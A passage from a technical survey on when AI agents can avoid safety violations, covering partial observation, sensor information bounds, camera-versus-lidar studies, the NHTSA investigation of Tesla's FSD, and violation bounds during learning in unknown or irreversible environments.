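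But looking is itself an action, and it helps only if it is safe in every state that is still possible. Carr and colleagues give the example of switching on a light, which is useful and harmless in most situations but not during a gas leak. Similarly, an arm without a touch sensor could find out whether the rice bottle is full by tilting it until something falls out, but that spill would be the violation it is meant to avoid.

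Sometimes an agent can safely learn the hidden state by testing it in small steps. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions*, study a program that sends data over a network link of unknown capacity. The program loses data whenever its rate reaches the capacity, and this loss is its only evidence of what the capacity is. The safety rule allows the rate to exceed the capacity by at most one unit. It also requires the program to keep trying higher rates until it reaches the capacity, so the program can't satisfy the rule by sending nothing.

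Suppose the capacity is known to be above 4. The program can safely try a rate of 5, which would exceed the capacity by less than 1, if at all. If no data is lost, the capacity is above 5 and the program can try 6. If data is lost, the capacity is between 4 and 5, and the program can stay at 5 without breaking the rule. Jumping from 4 to 6 would break the rule if the capacity were 4.5.

Delayed readings change what is safe. If news of a loss arrives one round late, the program must choose its next rate before it knows whether the attempt at 5 caused a loss, so trying 6 is as risky as the jump from 4. Pan and colleagues' software found the strategy of repeating 5 until the result arrives, which requires the program to remember that an attempt is pending.

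### The lava problem

A well-known puzzle shows what an agent can achieve with no useful readings. In the version that Majumdar and colleagues use, a robot stands in a row of five squares: 1, 2, the goal, 4 and lava. It is equally likely to start on any square except the lava. It can move left or right, but moving left from square 1 leaves it where it is. Once it reaches the goal or the lava, it stays there.

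Suppose that the sensor reports a random square, so that the readings contain no information. The robot can still move left once and then right twice:

| Start | After left | After right | After right again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Goal |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Goal |
| Goal | Goal | Goal | Goal |
| 4 | Goal | Goal | Goal |

The robot reaches the goal from every start and never touches the lava. Its belief support shrinks from four squares to two after the first move and to one after the third, even though it observes nothing. The moves remove the uncertainty because the wall and the goal cause paths from different starts to end up in the same square.

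Partial observation alone therefore does not imply violations. Here it delays the robot, which earns 1 for each step at the goal and 0.1 for each step on an ordinary square, over five steps. The blind sequence earns 3.425 on average. A robot that could see its square would walk straight to the goal and earn 4.1. Majumdar and colleagues calculate from the information in the readings that no policy with the useless sensor can earn more than 3.5, so the blind sequence is close to the best possible.

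Changing a single square of the layout makes zero violations infeasible, even with the same sensor and starting odds. If the wall at the left end is replaced with more lava, moving left from square 1 becomes fatal, as moving right from square 4 already was. The robot has no other actions, so either first move is fatal in one of these squares. It starts in each of them in a quarter of episodes, so every policy with the useless sensor now ends up in the lava at least 25% of the time. A robot that could see its square would still be perfectly safe.

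It also depends on reliable motors. If a move could go the wrong way, even a robot that could see its square would risk moving into the lava from square 4, just as the toy car with unreliable brakes risks a collision.

Kim and colleagues ran a hardware test in which a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to keep the wax below 72°C. The ordinary camera was nearly as uninformative here, since it reveals little about temperature, but lifting the pan early enough is safe whatever the exact temperature. Yet a safety filter trained only on camera images failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. The researchers then trained another model to predict infrared images as well, but gave it only the ordinary camera during the test. With this model, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

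Both filters had the same readings at the critical time, so the camera had not made the first filter's failures unavoidable. The second filter still could not determine how hot the wax was. It lifted the pan at widely varying temperatures, and on average earlier than a filter with a live infrared camera did. As in the lava problem, an agent with poor observations could be safe by giving up some performance.

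### A beacon with an unknown bias

In the lava problem, the robot eventually learns where it is. Pan and colleagues give an example in which the robot never does but still stays safe. It flies towards a wall seven steps away, advancing one unit per step. The wall has two doors, one at heights between 0 and 1 and one between 2 and 3. At each step the robot can change its height by up to one unit. It starts at an unknown height between 0 and 6 and gets information about its height only once, from a beacon one step into the flight. The beacon either always reports exactly one unit too high or always exactly one unit too low, and the robot is not told which.

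If the beacon reports 5, the robot may be at height 4 or 6. It can change height six more times before it reaches the wall. If it descends 3.5 units in total, it will be at 0.5 or 2.5, each inside a door, so it will fly through the wall without knowing which door it used.

In general, the robot remembers the reported height, adds each of its own movements to it, and moves until the total is 1.5. If the robot keeps its height before the beacon, reports range from −1 to 7, so the total has to change by at most 5.5 units, and six steps are enough. The indistinguishability argument does not apply because, although the two possible states require different doors, the same action leads to the right door in either state.

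It does apply if the upper door is moved to heights between 3 and 4. The two possible heights are always two units apart, and no two heights that far apart now both fit through the doors. For any report that leaves both errors possible, every flight path hits the wall in one of the two states. If the errors are equally likely given that report, every policy crashes at least half the time. A robot that could see its true height would have ample time to reach a door, so the task is infeasible with these readings but feasible with full knowledge.

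Even with the original doors, the robot needs its memory. Pan and colleagues prove this by considering a robot that reacts only to its latest reading. It can respond to the beacon with a single movement, of at most one unit up or down, and must then follow a fixed course. The target range for the remembered total is one unit wide, so one movement can correct for reports spanning three units. But the reports consistent with either error span four units, so some of them lead to a crash.

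The robot's memory must also be precise enough. Suppose it records only that its true height is within one unit of the remembered total. At a total of 1.5, its height could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5, including the stretch of wall between the doors. No action would then look safe, although a safe one exists. An agent that compresses its history too much can therefore mistake a feasible task for an infeasible one. If its summary instead leaves out a state that is still possible, an unsafe action can look safe.

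### Deciding whether a safe policy exists

The examples so far are small enough to solve by hand. For larger ones, a computer can run the recursion on belief supports, given a list of the possible transitions and readings. This gets harder as the number of states grows, because a model with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 supports, which is 31 for five states and more than a billion for 30.

Better algorithms avoid listing them all in many cases, but no algorithm can avoid the growth in every case. *On the Power of Imperfect Information* (Berwanger and Doyen, 2008) proves that the problem is EXPTIME-complete for safety games, in which an opponent picks the next state from the possible ones and the agent must stay safe whatever the opponent picks. This means that an algorithm can solve the problem in time exponential in the size of the model, but no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.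 Chatterjee and colleagues note that the same holds when chance picks the next state and the agent must be safe with probability one, since the agent must be able to survive any state that chance might pick. If the agent sees the full state, polynomial time is enough.

A safe policy may also need a very large memory. In an example from Chatterjee and colleagues, the agent enters one of several loops at random and cannot tell which loop it is in or its position in that loop. Suppose there are three loops, with 2, 3 and 5 states. At each step, the agent is equally likely to move to the next state in its loop or return to the start, and it can see when it has returned. It has one action for each loop, which is fatal in the last state of that loop and harmless elsewhere. Another action, reset, is safe only in the last state of a loop.

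To survive, the agent must count its steps since it entered a loop. If it entered the first loop, it is in that loop's last state after 4 steps, because 4 is a multiple of 2. Action 1 could therefore be fatal, but action 2 is safe because 4 is not a multiple of 3. After 30 steps, the agent is in the last state of whichever loop it entered, because 30 is a multiple of 2, 3 and 5. Every numbered action is then fatal in one of the loops, and only reset is safe in all of them. The agent therefore has to count to 30, although the loops have only ten states in total.

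With ten loops of prime length, from 2 to 29, there are 129 loop states and the agent has to count to 6,469,693,230. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that no policy with fewer memory states than that can be safe with probability one, even if it randomises. But even with three loops, the agent stays in a loop long enough to need the reset only about once in 540 million entries, so an agent with a smaller counter could run for years before its first violation.

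A guarantee that allows a small probability of violations is harder to check than one that allows none. Over runs of unlimited length, finding the highest achievable probability of staying safe is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every model, and Chatterjee and colleagues point out that even approximating it is undecidable. This probability depends on the agent's exact beliefs, of which there can be infinitely many. Checking for zero violations is easier because it depends only on which states are possible, and a finite model has finitely many sets of possible states (belief supports). For an episode with a fixed number of steps, the highest probability can in principle be computed because the number of possible histories is finite.

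Some restrictions on the sensor make the general problem tractable in theory. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing POMDPs*, study models in which the readings reveal the agent's exact state from time to time. They show that an algorithm can approximate the best probability of meeting a goal in these models in exponential time, for a broad class of goals that includes safety.

Worst-case results do not rule out success on practical problems. Pan and colleagues built a program, Verena, that searches for a compact memory instead of working through all belief supports. This also lets it handle positions and speeds that vary continuously, where the number of supports may be infinite. They tested it on 30 problems involving drones, ground robots, a spacecraft landing and network traffic. Verena solved 29, in a median time of 15.6 seconds, either producing a safe strategy or proving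 that none exists. A version that stored only the last three readings solved 12.

Ten of the 30 problems have no safe strategy. Pan and colleagues created them by making the sensors less accurate or the safety margins tighter. In the landing problem, which they based on the Mars Polar Lander, the controller must shut down the engine at touchdown, but the touchdown sensor is unreliable. Shutting down too early can crash the spacecraft, and shutting down too late breaks the landing protocol. If the sensor error is small, the controller can find a shutdown time that is acceptable in every state still possible, but if the error is large enough, no such time exists.

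## How much a given sensor limits safety

The proof for hidden states covers sensors that give the same readings in two states, but most sensors distinguish states better than that. A blurred image or a noisy distance reading makes some states more probable than others without settling which one is real, so the best policy fails less often than a blind one but may still fail too often. Majumdar and colleagues derive an upper bound on how often any policy can succeed with a given sensor. They compute it from the success rate of the best blind action and how much information a reading carries about the state.

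### Measuring what a reading tells

In a task with a single decision, a robot gets a sensor reading o, picks an action, and either succeeds or fails. Without the reading, the robot can do no better than to always take the action that succeeds most often, which has success rate q.

Mutual information measures what the reading adds. For each state s, compare how probable the reading is in that state, P(o | s), with how probable it is overall, P(o). The mutual information is the average logarithm of this ratio over all states and readings:

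I(o; s) = average of ln [ P(o | s) / P(o) ].

It is zero if each reading has the same probability in every state. It is measured in nats when computed with the natural logarithm. One bit, enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers, is ln 2 nats, or about 0.693 nats.

The warehouse robot must again turn left or right without stopping, but the pallet is now equally likely to block either aisle, so q = 0.5. A dusty mirror at the junction shows the pallet in the correct aisle 86.6% of the time. Each of the two readings has an overall probability of 0.5. The ratio is 0.866/0.5 for a correct reading, with a logarithm of 0.549, and 0.134/0.5 for a wrong one, with a logarithm of −1.317. The average logarithm is 0.866 × 0.549 − 0.134 × 1.317, or about 0.30 nats.

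### From information to a cap on success

The bound also needs a measure of how far apart two success rates are. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between success rates p and q is

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

It is zero when p = q and grows as p rises above q. The theorem states that no policy can have a success rate above

p_max = the largest p for which kl(p, q) ≤ I(o; s).

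This is called the KL inverse. We find it by raising p from the blind success rate, q, until its divergence from q equals the information in the reading.

The proof compares the real sensor with a fake one that produces each reading as often as the real sensor does overall, but regardless of the state. With the fake sensor, a policy's actions are independent of the state, so its success rate cannot exceed q. The KL divergence between the two sensors' readings, averaged over states, is I(o; s). Success depends on the reading only through the action, and processing the readings cannot increase this divergence. The KL divergence between the policy's success rates with the real and fake sensors is therefore at most I(o; s). If the fake-sensor success rate is below q, the cap on the real success rate is only lower, so the bound still holds with q.

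With q = 0.5 and 0.3 nats, the cap is about 87%. A 90% success rate is out of reach, because kl(0.9, 0.5) is 0.37. At least 13% of trials therefore end in a violation, whatever the policy. The robot at the junction reaches this cap simply by trusting the mirror. For q = 0.5, the cap rises with information as follows:

| Information (nats) | Highest possible success rate | Lowest possible violation rate |
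|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 72% | 28% |
| 0.3 | 87% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 98% | 2% |
| 0.693 (one bit) | 100% | 0% |

The reading must provide most of a bit of information before violations become rare. When it provides no information, the cap equals q, which agrees with the earlier result for two states with one history.

### The information that zero violations requires

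Zero violations means p = 1. The second term of kl(p, q) then vanishes and the first becomes ln(1/q), so a policy without violations can exist only if

I(o; s) ≥ ln(1/q).

For q = 0.5, this is ln 2 nats, or one bit. If the best blind action succeeds only one time in ten, the reading must carry at least ln 10 nats, or about 3.3 bits. If some blind action always succeeds, the requirement is zero.

That last case matters for robots that are allowed to stand still. If success only means avoiding violations, a robot that never moves has q = 1, and the bound doesn't show how much its sensor limits safety. A useful cap for tasks like those in Safety Gym requires defining success as earning a required reward without any violation. A cap below 100% then means that some episodes end in a violation or earn too little reward, but it doesn't show which.

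A sensor can meet the requirement even when no safe policy exists, because its information may be irrelevant to the hazard. Suppose the mirror is gone and the robot's only sensor reports whether the floor is grey or green, where each colour has probability one half and is independent of the pallet. The reading carries one bit about the state, so the cap is 100%, yet the robot crashes half the time. Majumdar and colleagues call their cap the "task-relevant information potential", but it depends on the task only through q. The information term counts everything the sensor reveals, so a sharp camera image can contribute thousands of bits about the scene ahead while revealing nothing about a hazard behind the robot.

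One can fix this by replacing the state with a list of the actions that are safe in it. The proof still works, because no other feature of the state affects success. The floor colour then has no effect on the cap, which falls to 50%.

Even relevant information may be too weak to change a decision. With the original odds, the pallet is on the right 90% of the time, so always turning left succeeds 90% of the time and zero violations requires only ln(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats. A mirror that is correct 90% of the time carries 0.146 nats, so the bound does not rule out zero violations. But when this mirror shows the pallet on the left, it is as likely to be wrong as right. The pallet is on the left and correctly shown in 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of encounters, and on the right but wrongly shown in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. The mirror therefore doesn't help the robot, which still crashes in 10% of encounters.

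The exact condition for zero violations is still that, for every possible sensor reading, the robot has at least one action that is safe in every situation consistent with that reading. The information bound can show that this condition fails but never that it holds. It also gives a lower limit on how often the robot will fail.

### Five rays against fifty

Majumdar and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated robot that has to get past six cylindrical obstacles, placed at random positions in a strip two metres wide and about a metre ahead of the robot. The robot takes one depth reading, picks one of ten fixed paths, and follows it to the end. It scores 0 if it collides and 1 otherwise.

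The depth sensor measures distances along rays spread over 90 degrees, up to a range of 1.5 metres. In the main comparison, each ray had a 5% chance of missing an obstacle and reporting the maximum range. Otherwise it reported the distance with a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, which is large for obstacles a metre away.

With 5 rays, the cap on collision-free runs was 79%, so at least 21% of runs must end in a collision. A neural network that used 50 rays avoided collisions in about 86% of runs, so no improvement in software could bring the 5-ray robot level with the 50-ray robot on this task. The cap holds with 95% confidence, because the calculation estimates q and the information from random samples and so has a small chance of giving too low a cap.

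Comparing the cap for one sensor with a score achieved using the other gives stronger evidence than training one network per sensor and comparing their scores, since the network with the lower score might just be badly trained. This comparison doesn't explain why collisions still occur in about 14% of runs with 50 rays. Those could be due to the noise, the network, or layouts in which obstacles block all ten paths.

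The same method distinguishes sensors that differ in noise or range. In a test with 10 rays and a 10% chance of missing an obstacle, a network using a sensor with a noise level of 0.1 metres exceeded the cap for noise levels of 0.4 and 0.5 metres. In another test, a network using a sensor with a range of 1.5 metres exceeded the cap for a range of 0.9 metres, which barely reaches the obstacles.

### Where the bound is hard to use

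Computing the information requires the probability of each starting state and of each sensor reading in each state. A standard noise model supplies the reading probabilities for a depth sensor, but nobody has such a formula for a real camera on a real street. If the model is noisier than the real sensor, the computed cap may be too low. Majumdar and colleagues leave inaccurate sensor models to future work.

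Tasks with several decisions need a recursion that starts at the last step. At each step, the calculation finds the most reward the robot could still collect if it ignored the current reading but used all later ones. It divides this reward by the number of steps left, applies the KL inverse with the information in the current reading, and multiplies the result by the number of steps left. The calculation for the previous step then uses this result.

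The calculation has to cover every possible sequence of actions, so it works only for short tasks with a finite set of actions. In one example, a robot tracks a falling ball by choosing among nine speeds at each of five steps, which gives 9⁵ = 59,049 sequences. Even with only two actions, a 1,000-step Safety Gym episode would have about 10³⁰¹ sequences. Applying the bound to just the first few steps and assuming a perfect score afterwards still gives a valid bound, but it leaves out any violations that the sensor's limits make unavoidable later.

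The cap can also be higher than what any policy achieves. Other measures of divergence give other valid caps, and one can use the lowest. In the lava problem, the best measure depended on the sensor's accuracy.

The method can't yet be applied to the single-camera study because the episodes are too long and a sharp image contains enough information to push the cap to 100%, unless everything irrelevant to safety is discarded first. The bound makes the first premise of Remark 3 measurable in principle, but it does not provide the missing proof.

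### One sensor or several

Majumdar and colleagues combine the outputs of all sensors into one reading, and their bound depends on the content of that reading rather than the number of sensors. An extra sensor can't make the best policy worse, because the robot can ignore it. It makes zero violations possible only if it distinguishes states that have no safe action in common. At the warehouse junction, a second camera beside the first would show the same shelves, while a ceiling camera would show the pallet. For the arm that poured from an opaque bottle, a touch sensor gave information that a second camera aimed at the bottle could not have given.

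Extra sensors can also reduce noise, but adding one does not always raise the success rate. Suppose the pallet is again equally likely to be on either side, and the junction has a second dusty mirror that is also correct 86.6% of the time, with errors independent of the first mirror's. The mirrors agree in 77% of encounters. In the other 23%, their evidence cancels out and the robot has to guess. Its overall success rate is 0.75 + 0.232/2 = 0.866, the same as with one mirror, although the information has risen to 0.45 nats and the cap to 93%. A third such mirror and a majority vote would raise the success rate to 95%.

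The second mirror helps much more if the robot can stop safely whenever the two mirrors disagree. It then crashes only when both are wrong, which happens in 0.134², or 1.8%, of encounters if their errors are independent. But two cameras in the same fog tend to fail together, which is a reason to combine different kinds of sensor.

### Camera, lidar and both on a humanoid robot

*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, 2026) compared three learned safety filters, which used a forward-facing camera, a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), or both. The robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid, walked toward a goal with blue bins near its path. Each filter checked the robot's velocity commands and replaced any that seemed likely to bring it too close to a bin. The set-ups differed only in the sensors and the networks that processed their data.

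Li trained and tested the filters in simulation, then tested them on a real robot in ten fixed arrangements with one bin. Between two rounds of real tests, Li retrained the filters on 157 walks that a person had steered by remote control.

| Filter | Simulation: share of trials with a collision | Real robot, before retraining | Real robot, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
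| Camera | 0.30 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Lidar | 0.20 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Both | 0.18 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Li concludes that combining the sensors is more reliable than using either alone, but the evidence for an advantage over lidar alone is weak. After retraining, the lidar filter and the combined filter had the same number of collisions, and the combined filter completed 8 trials rather than 7. In simulation, the difference between them is 0.02, which is smaller than an inconsistency in the data. By Li's definitions, a trial with a collision cannot count as a success, so the success and collision rates should add up to at most 1. They add up to 1.04 without a filter, 1.02 with the camera filter, and 1.01 with two other variants.

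Lidar's advantage over the camera is larger and appears in all three tests. But if the two retrained filters were equally safe on the real robot, a gap as wide as 5 to 1 would still occur by chance about one time in seven.

On this task, the robot needs to know where the bins are. Lidar measures that directly, so colour adds little. Colour would matter on a task with traffic lights, because a light is at the same distance whether it is red or green.

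The table compares each sensor together with the filter trained on it, so it does not show that the camera made any collision unavoidable. The robot could have stood still, and retraining cut its collisions from eight to five with the same camera. Separating the sensor's effect from the filter's would require a cap like the one for the 5-ray sensor.

### The dispute over camera-only driving

Majumdar and colleagues motivate their work by asking whether cars that rely on cameras alone, the approach Tesla favours, have a higher minimum collision rate than cars with many kinds of sensor, such as Waymo's robotaxis. They do not calculate a cap on safety for either. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating a narrower question, which is whether Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), fails to detect when its view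 is impaired and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes that the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's own analysis found that a later update might have affected three of the nine. In March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers 3.2 million vehicles according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*. A July letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), gave Tesla until August 12 to supply material related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", and any tests in poor visibility from before or after its 2021 switch to cameras alone.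 The crashes do not establish that cameras alone impose a higher minimum collision rate, because a car whose camera is blinded by glare can still respond safely if the system detects the problem early enough to slow down or hand over control. Tests of the same cars with and without radar would be relevant evidence.

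## Why learning in an unknown environment costs violations

Even a perfect sensor does not keep an agent safe if the agent doesn't know what its actions do. Remark 3 lists the unknown environment as a separate reason for violations. One can prove this when the agent has no action that it knows to be safe.

### Two environments with the same data

A robot must pull one of two levers to open a hatch. One lever opens it, and the other drops a heavy press, which is a violation. The robot sees the levers and everything around them perfectly, but it doesn't know which lever does what. In environment A the left lever opens the hatch, and in environment B the right one does.

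Before the first pull, the robot has the same data in both environments, so it pulls the left lever with the same probability x in both. Its chance of a violation is 1 − x in A and x in B. These chances add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. A better learning algorithm would not help, because the robot has nothing to learn from until it pulls a lever.

The calculation is the same as for the pallet at the blind junction, and one could even describe the wiring of the levers as a hidden state that never changes. But the pallet may block either aisle at the next encounter, so the robot learns nothing from a crash about where the pallet will be next. At even odds, the robot can expect 50 crashes in 100 encounters. By contrast, one pull of a lever reveals the wiring for all later openings, whether or not the press drops. If both wirings are equally likely, the robot can expect half a violation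 in 100 openings.

The number of violations depends on how much the robot has to learn. On a panel of ten levers where only one is safe, a robot that never repeats a mistake drops the press an average of 4.5 times before it finds the safe lever. With 20 such panels, each wired independently, it drops the press an average of 90 times. If all 20 panels share the same wiring and the robot knows this, the average is 4.5 again.

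As with a safe stop at the junction, the proof fails if the robot knows that leaving the levers alone is safe, but a robot that leaves them alone never opens the hatch.

### Safe until shown otherwise

Xiong and colleagues, whose agent sees its state but has to learn the hazards and the dynamics, conclude that it cannot achieve "absolute zero violation", and ask how small it can keep the total. They assume that the number of states is finite, that every episode begins in the same safe place, and that some policy avoids all violations. Each time the agent enters a state, it receives a noisy reading of that state's cost. In every episode, their algorithm, SUCBVI, goes through these steps:

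1. It averages the cost readings for each state and subtracts a margin, which shrinks as the agent visits the state more often. It treats the state as forbidden only if the result is still above the threshold.
2. It runs the recursion for potentially unsafe states, using only the transitions that it has seen so far.
3. It plans for the highest reward among the actions that still look safe, with a bonus for actions that it has rarely tried.
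4. It follows the plan for one episode and adds any new transitions to its lists.

Treating everything unknown as forbidden instead would leave an agent without prior knowledge no permitted action at all.

Violations then come from surprises and from noise. A surprise is a transition that the agent has not seen before. It can cause violations for the rest of the episode, adding up to 1 to the total for each of the episode's H steps. But every surprise adds an entry to the lists. With S states, A actions, and separate lists for each step of the episode, the lists can gain at most S²AH entries, so surprises contribute at most S²AH² to the total.

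Noise matters because a forbidden state barely over the threshold can appear safe. After n visits to a state, the average cost reading is accurate to about 1/√n, so a state that still appears safe can exceed the threshold by only about that much. Its total excess over n visits is therefore at most about 1 + 1/√2 + ... + 1/√n, or roughly 2√n. Training lasts T = KH steps, where K is the number of episodes and H is the number of steps in each. The bound summed over all S states is largest when each state is visited T/S times, which gives S × 2√(T/S) = 2√(ST).

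With high probability, the total violation is therefore at most of the order of √(ST) + S²AH², leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

### What square-root growth means

For 100 states, the part due to noise grows like this:

| Training steps, T | Total violation, √(ST) | Average per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.001 |

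This is called sublinear growth. The average violation per step falls towards zero, while the total violation keeps rising without limit. When the agent takes four times as many steps, the average halves and the total doubles. The total adds up how far the costs exceed the threshold, so a total of 1,000 could come from 2,000 steps with an excess of 0.5 each or 100,000 steps with an excess of 0.01 each.

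States just over the threshold cause this growth. An agent needs about 1/g² visits to recognise that a state exceeds the threshold by g, and each visit adds g to the total violation, so learning to avoid the state adds about 1/g. An excess of 0.5 takes about four visits and adds 2 to the total, while an excess of 0.01 takes about 10,000 visits and adds 100.

If every forbidden state's cost exceeds the threshold by at least some gap, the bound becomes S/gap + S²AH², which now grows only logarithmically with T. This applies when each step has a cost of either 0 or 1, as in Safety Gym, because a threshold of 0 then gives a gap of 1.

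A constant bound can still be large. With 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps per episode, S²AH² is 16 million. Total violation can grow by at most 1 per step, so the bound is uninformative for the first 16 million steps. The bound allows for actions that can lead to any state. If each action had at most two possible outcomes, the same proof would give 320,000. Neither figure applies to the single-camera study, because its robots did not see their state and had far too many possible images to keep a list for each.

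Some algorithms violate the safety limit only during an early phase. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, its agent exceeds the limit by at most a fixed amount in each episode of an estimation phase and never afterwards. An agent that starts with a policy known to be safe can, with high probability, avoid these early violations too by using that policy until its estimates are good enough, as in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025).

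### The least that a working agent must pay

Xiong and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on √(ST) in general if it has to earn reward. They measure reward by regret, which is how much less reward the agent earns than the best policy that has no violations. The reward per step is at most 1, so the total over K episodes of H steps is at most HK. The theorem applies to algorithms whose expected regret is at most HK/24, about 4% of that maximum, in every environment.

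The proof uses a building with many rooms. The agent spends the first third of each episode walking to a room and the rest of the episode in it. One room is safe but gives no reward. Every other room gives a reward of 1 per step. In one version of the building, all the rooms with rewards exceed the safety threshold by a tiny amount Δ. In each of the other versions, exactly one of those rooms is safe. The safety readings are noisy, so the agent can find out whether a room is safe only by spending time there.

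An agent that always chooses the room without reward commits no violations, but it misses too much reward in the versions where a room with reward is safe. To meet the reward requirement, an agent has to keep using the rooms with reward until it has good evidence that none of them is safe. If none is safe, every step of that search is a violation.

Suppose there are 100 paying rooms and the agent spends a million steps in rooms. The proof sets Δ to √(100/4,000,000) = 0.005. Even 10,000 readings in each room, with a standard deviation of 1, would leave an error of about 0.01 in each average, twice the difference the agent is looking for. If the agent spends half its steps in the paying rooms, its total violation is 500,000 × 0.005 = 2,500. With four times as many steps, Δ halves and the total doubles to 5,000. Xiong and colleagues show that an agent with low enough regret has at least a 6%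 chance of spending half or more of its episodes in the paying rooms, so its expected total violation grows like √(ST).

Unlike Remark 3, this theorem states how much reward the agent must earn. But the harm is slight, because the cost in each room that gives reward is only just over the limit. A robot that either touches a hazard or doesn't falls under the clearly marked case, where the total need not keep growing. For this robot, the argument from the two levers is a better reason to expect some violations during learning.

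### When one violation ends the learning

All these totals assume that the agent can start again after a violation. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) argues that a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well later. In its "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Two possible environments differ in which action is which, and the agent sees its state but can't tell which environment it is in. It still has a 50% chance of choosing wrongly in one of the two environments, and it can't recover after learning which action was right.

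If an agent faces ten choices of this kind in unrelated situations, with even odds each time, its probability of surviving them all is 1/1,024. Real situations are seldom unrelated, though, and an agent may be able to ask someone who knows. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that even these two advantages together are not always enough to avoid catastrophe.

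In their model, the agent sees an input at each of T steps and takes an action, or asks a mentor and does what the mentor would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of surviving all T steps. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The agent never observes the probabilities. It learns only from the mentor's answers.
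- Advice carries over to similar inputs. Using the mentor's answer for a different input changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two inputs.
- The number of questions grows more slowly than T, so the agent asks less and less often.

For any algorithm of this kind, the worst-case gap between the mentor's chance of survival and the agent's tends to 1 as T grows. In the environments used to prove this, the mentor always survives and the agent almost certainly does not. The result holds even if the inputs are random points between 0 and 1, and even if the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance.

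The proof divides the line from 0 to 1 into equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which of two actions is correct there. The wrong action is most dangerous in the middle of a section and harmless at the edges, so the correct action can switch from one section to the next without breaking the rule about similar inputs. The agent therefore learns nothing about other sections from an answer about one. It has to guess in sections where it never asks, and on average it guesses wrong in half of them.

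The number of sections has to be chosen with care. Take a million steps, 100 questions and L = 1:

| Sections | Average risk per wrong action | Agent's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 400 | 100%, if it asks once in each section |
| 10,000 | 1 in 40,000 | About 4 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 4 million | About 88% |

Plaut and colleagues set the number of sections to the square root of the product of the number of questions and the number of steps, which is 10,000 here. With too few sections, the agent could ask about all of them, and with too many, each would be so narrow that a wrong action would carry hardly any risk. With 10,000 sections, the agent makes about 495,000 mistakes, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000.

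The theorem shows that similarity between situations and occasional advice cannot guarantee safety in every environment. It doesn't show that any one fixed environment is fatal, because these environments become more intricate as T grows. The same paper proves that similarity and occasional advice can guarantee safety if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is simple enough to learn. The ban on observing risk also matters, because an agent that could notice a near miss would learn the correct action for a whole section from one clear warning.

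### A safe action that leaves the task undone

The agent in this proof has no action known to be safe everywhere. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) adds such an action but removes the mentor. At each step the agent can abstain, which always gives a reward of 0, or commit to an existing policy, which gives a reward of at most 1 with no lower limit. Similar inputs give similar rewards, and the agent knows one input where committing gives a positive reward. When the agent abstains, it learns nothing about the reward it would have received by committing.

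Suppose every input lies at distance T from the familiar one. Committing might earn 1 every time or lose LT − 1 every time, and the agent can't tell which until it first commits. With L = 1 and T = 1,000 steps, a single commitment loses 999 in the bad case, while never committing forgoes 1,000 in the good case. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T here. Because a safe action is available, the agent is never forced to cause harm, but if it always takes that action, it earns no reward, like the parked robot.

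Their result depends on all the inputs being far from anything familiar. For inputs that keep coming from one fixed distribution, they give an algorithm whose average regret per step tends to zero. It commits only when an input is close enough to familiar ones to limit the possible loss.

### Agents that never stop exploring

An agent can also come to harm by exploring too thoroughly. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that are guaranteed to act optimally in the long run in any computable environment. "Optimally" here means as well as possible from the agent's present position, so an agent caught in a trap where its actions no longer make any difference counts as optimal.

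This guarantee requires the agent to keep trying every sequence of actions. Suppose the agent stops trying some sequence after 50 attempts. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the real one for those 50 attempts, then gives the maximum reward forever after the 51st. The agent cannot tell the two environments apart, and its guarantee covers both, so it has to try again. The same reasoning applies after any number of attempts.

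If one of those sequences can destroy the agent, it eventually will. With a risk of 1 in 1,000 per attempt, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability one, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it. When the event is the agent's own destruction, they describe the agent as ending up "destroyed" or "incapacitated". The proof assumes that the real environment doesn't offer near-maximum reward forever, because an agent that found such a reward could stop exploring.

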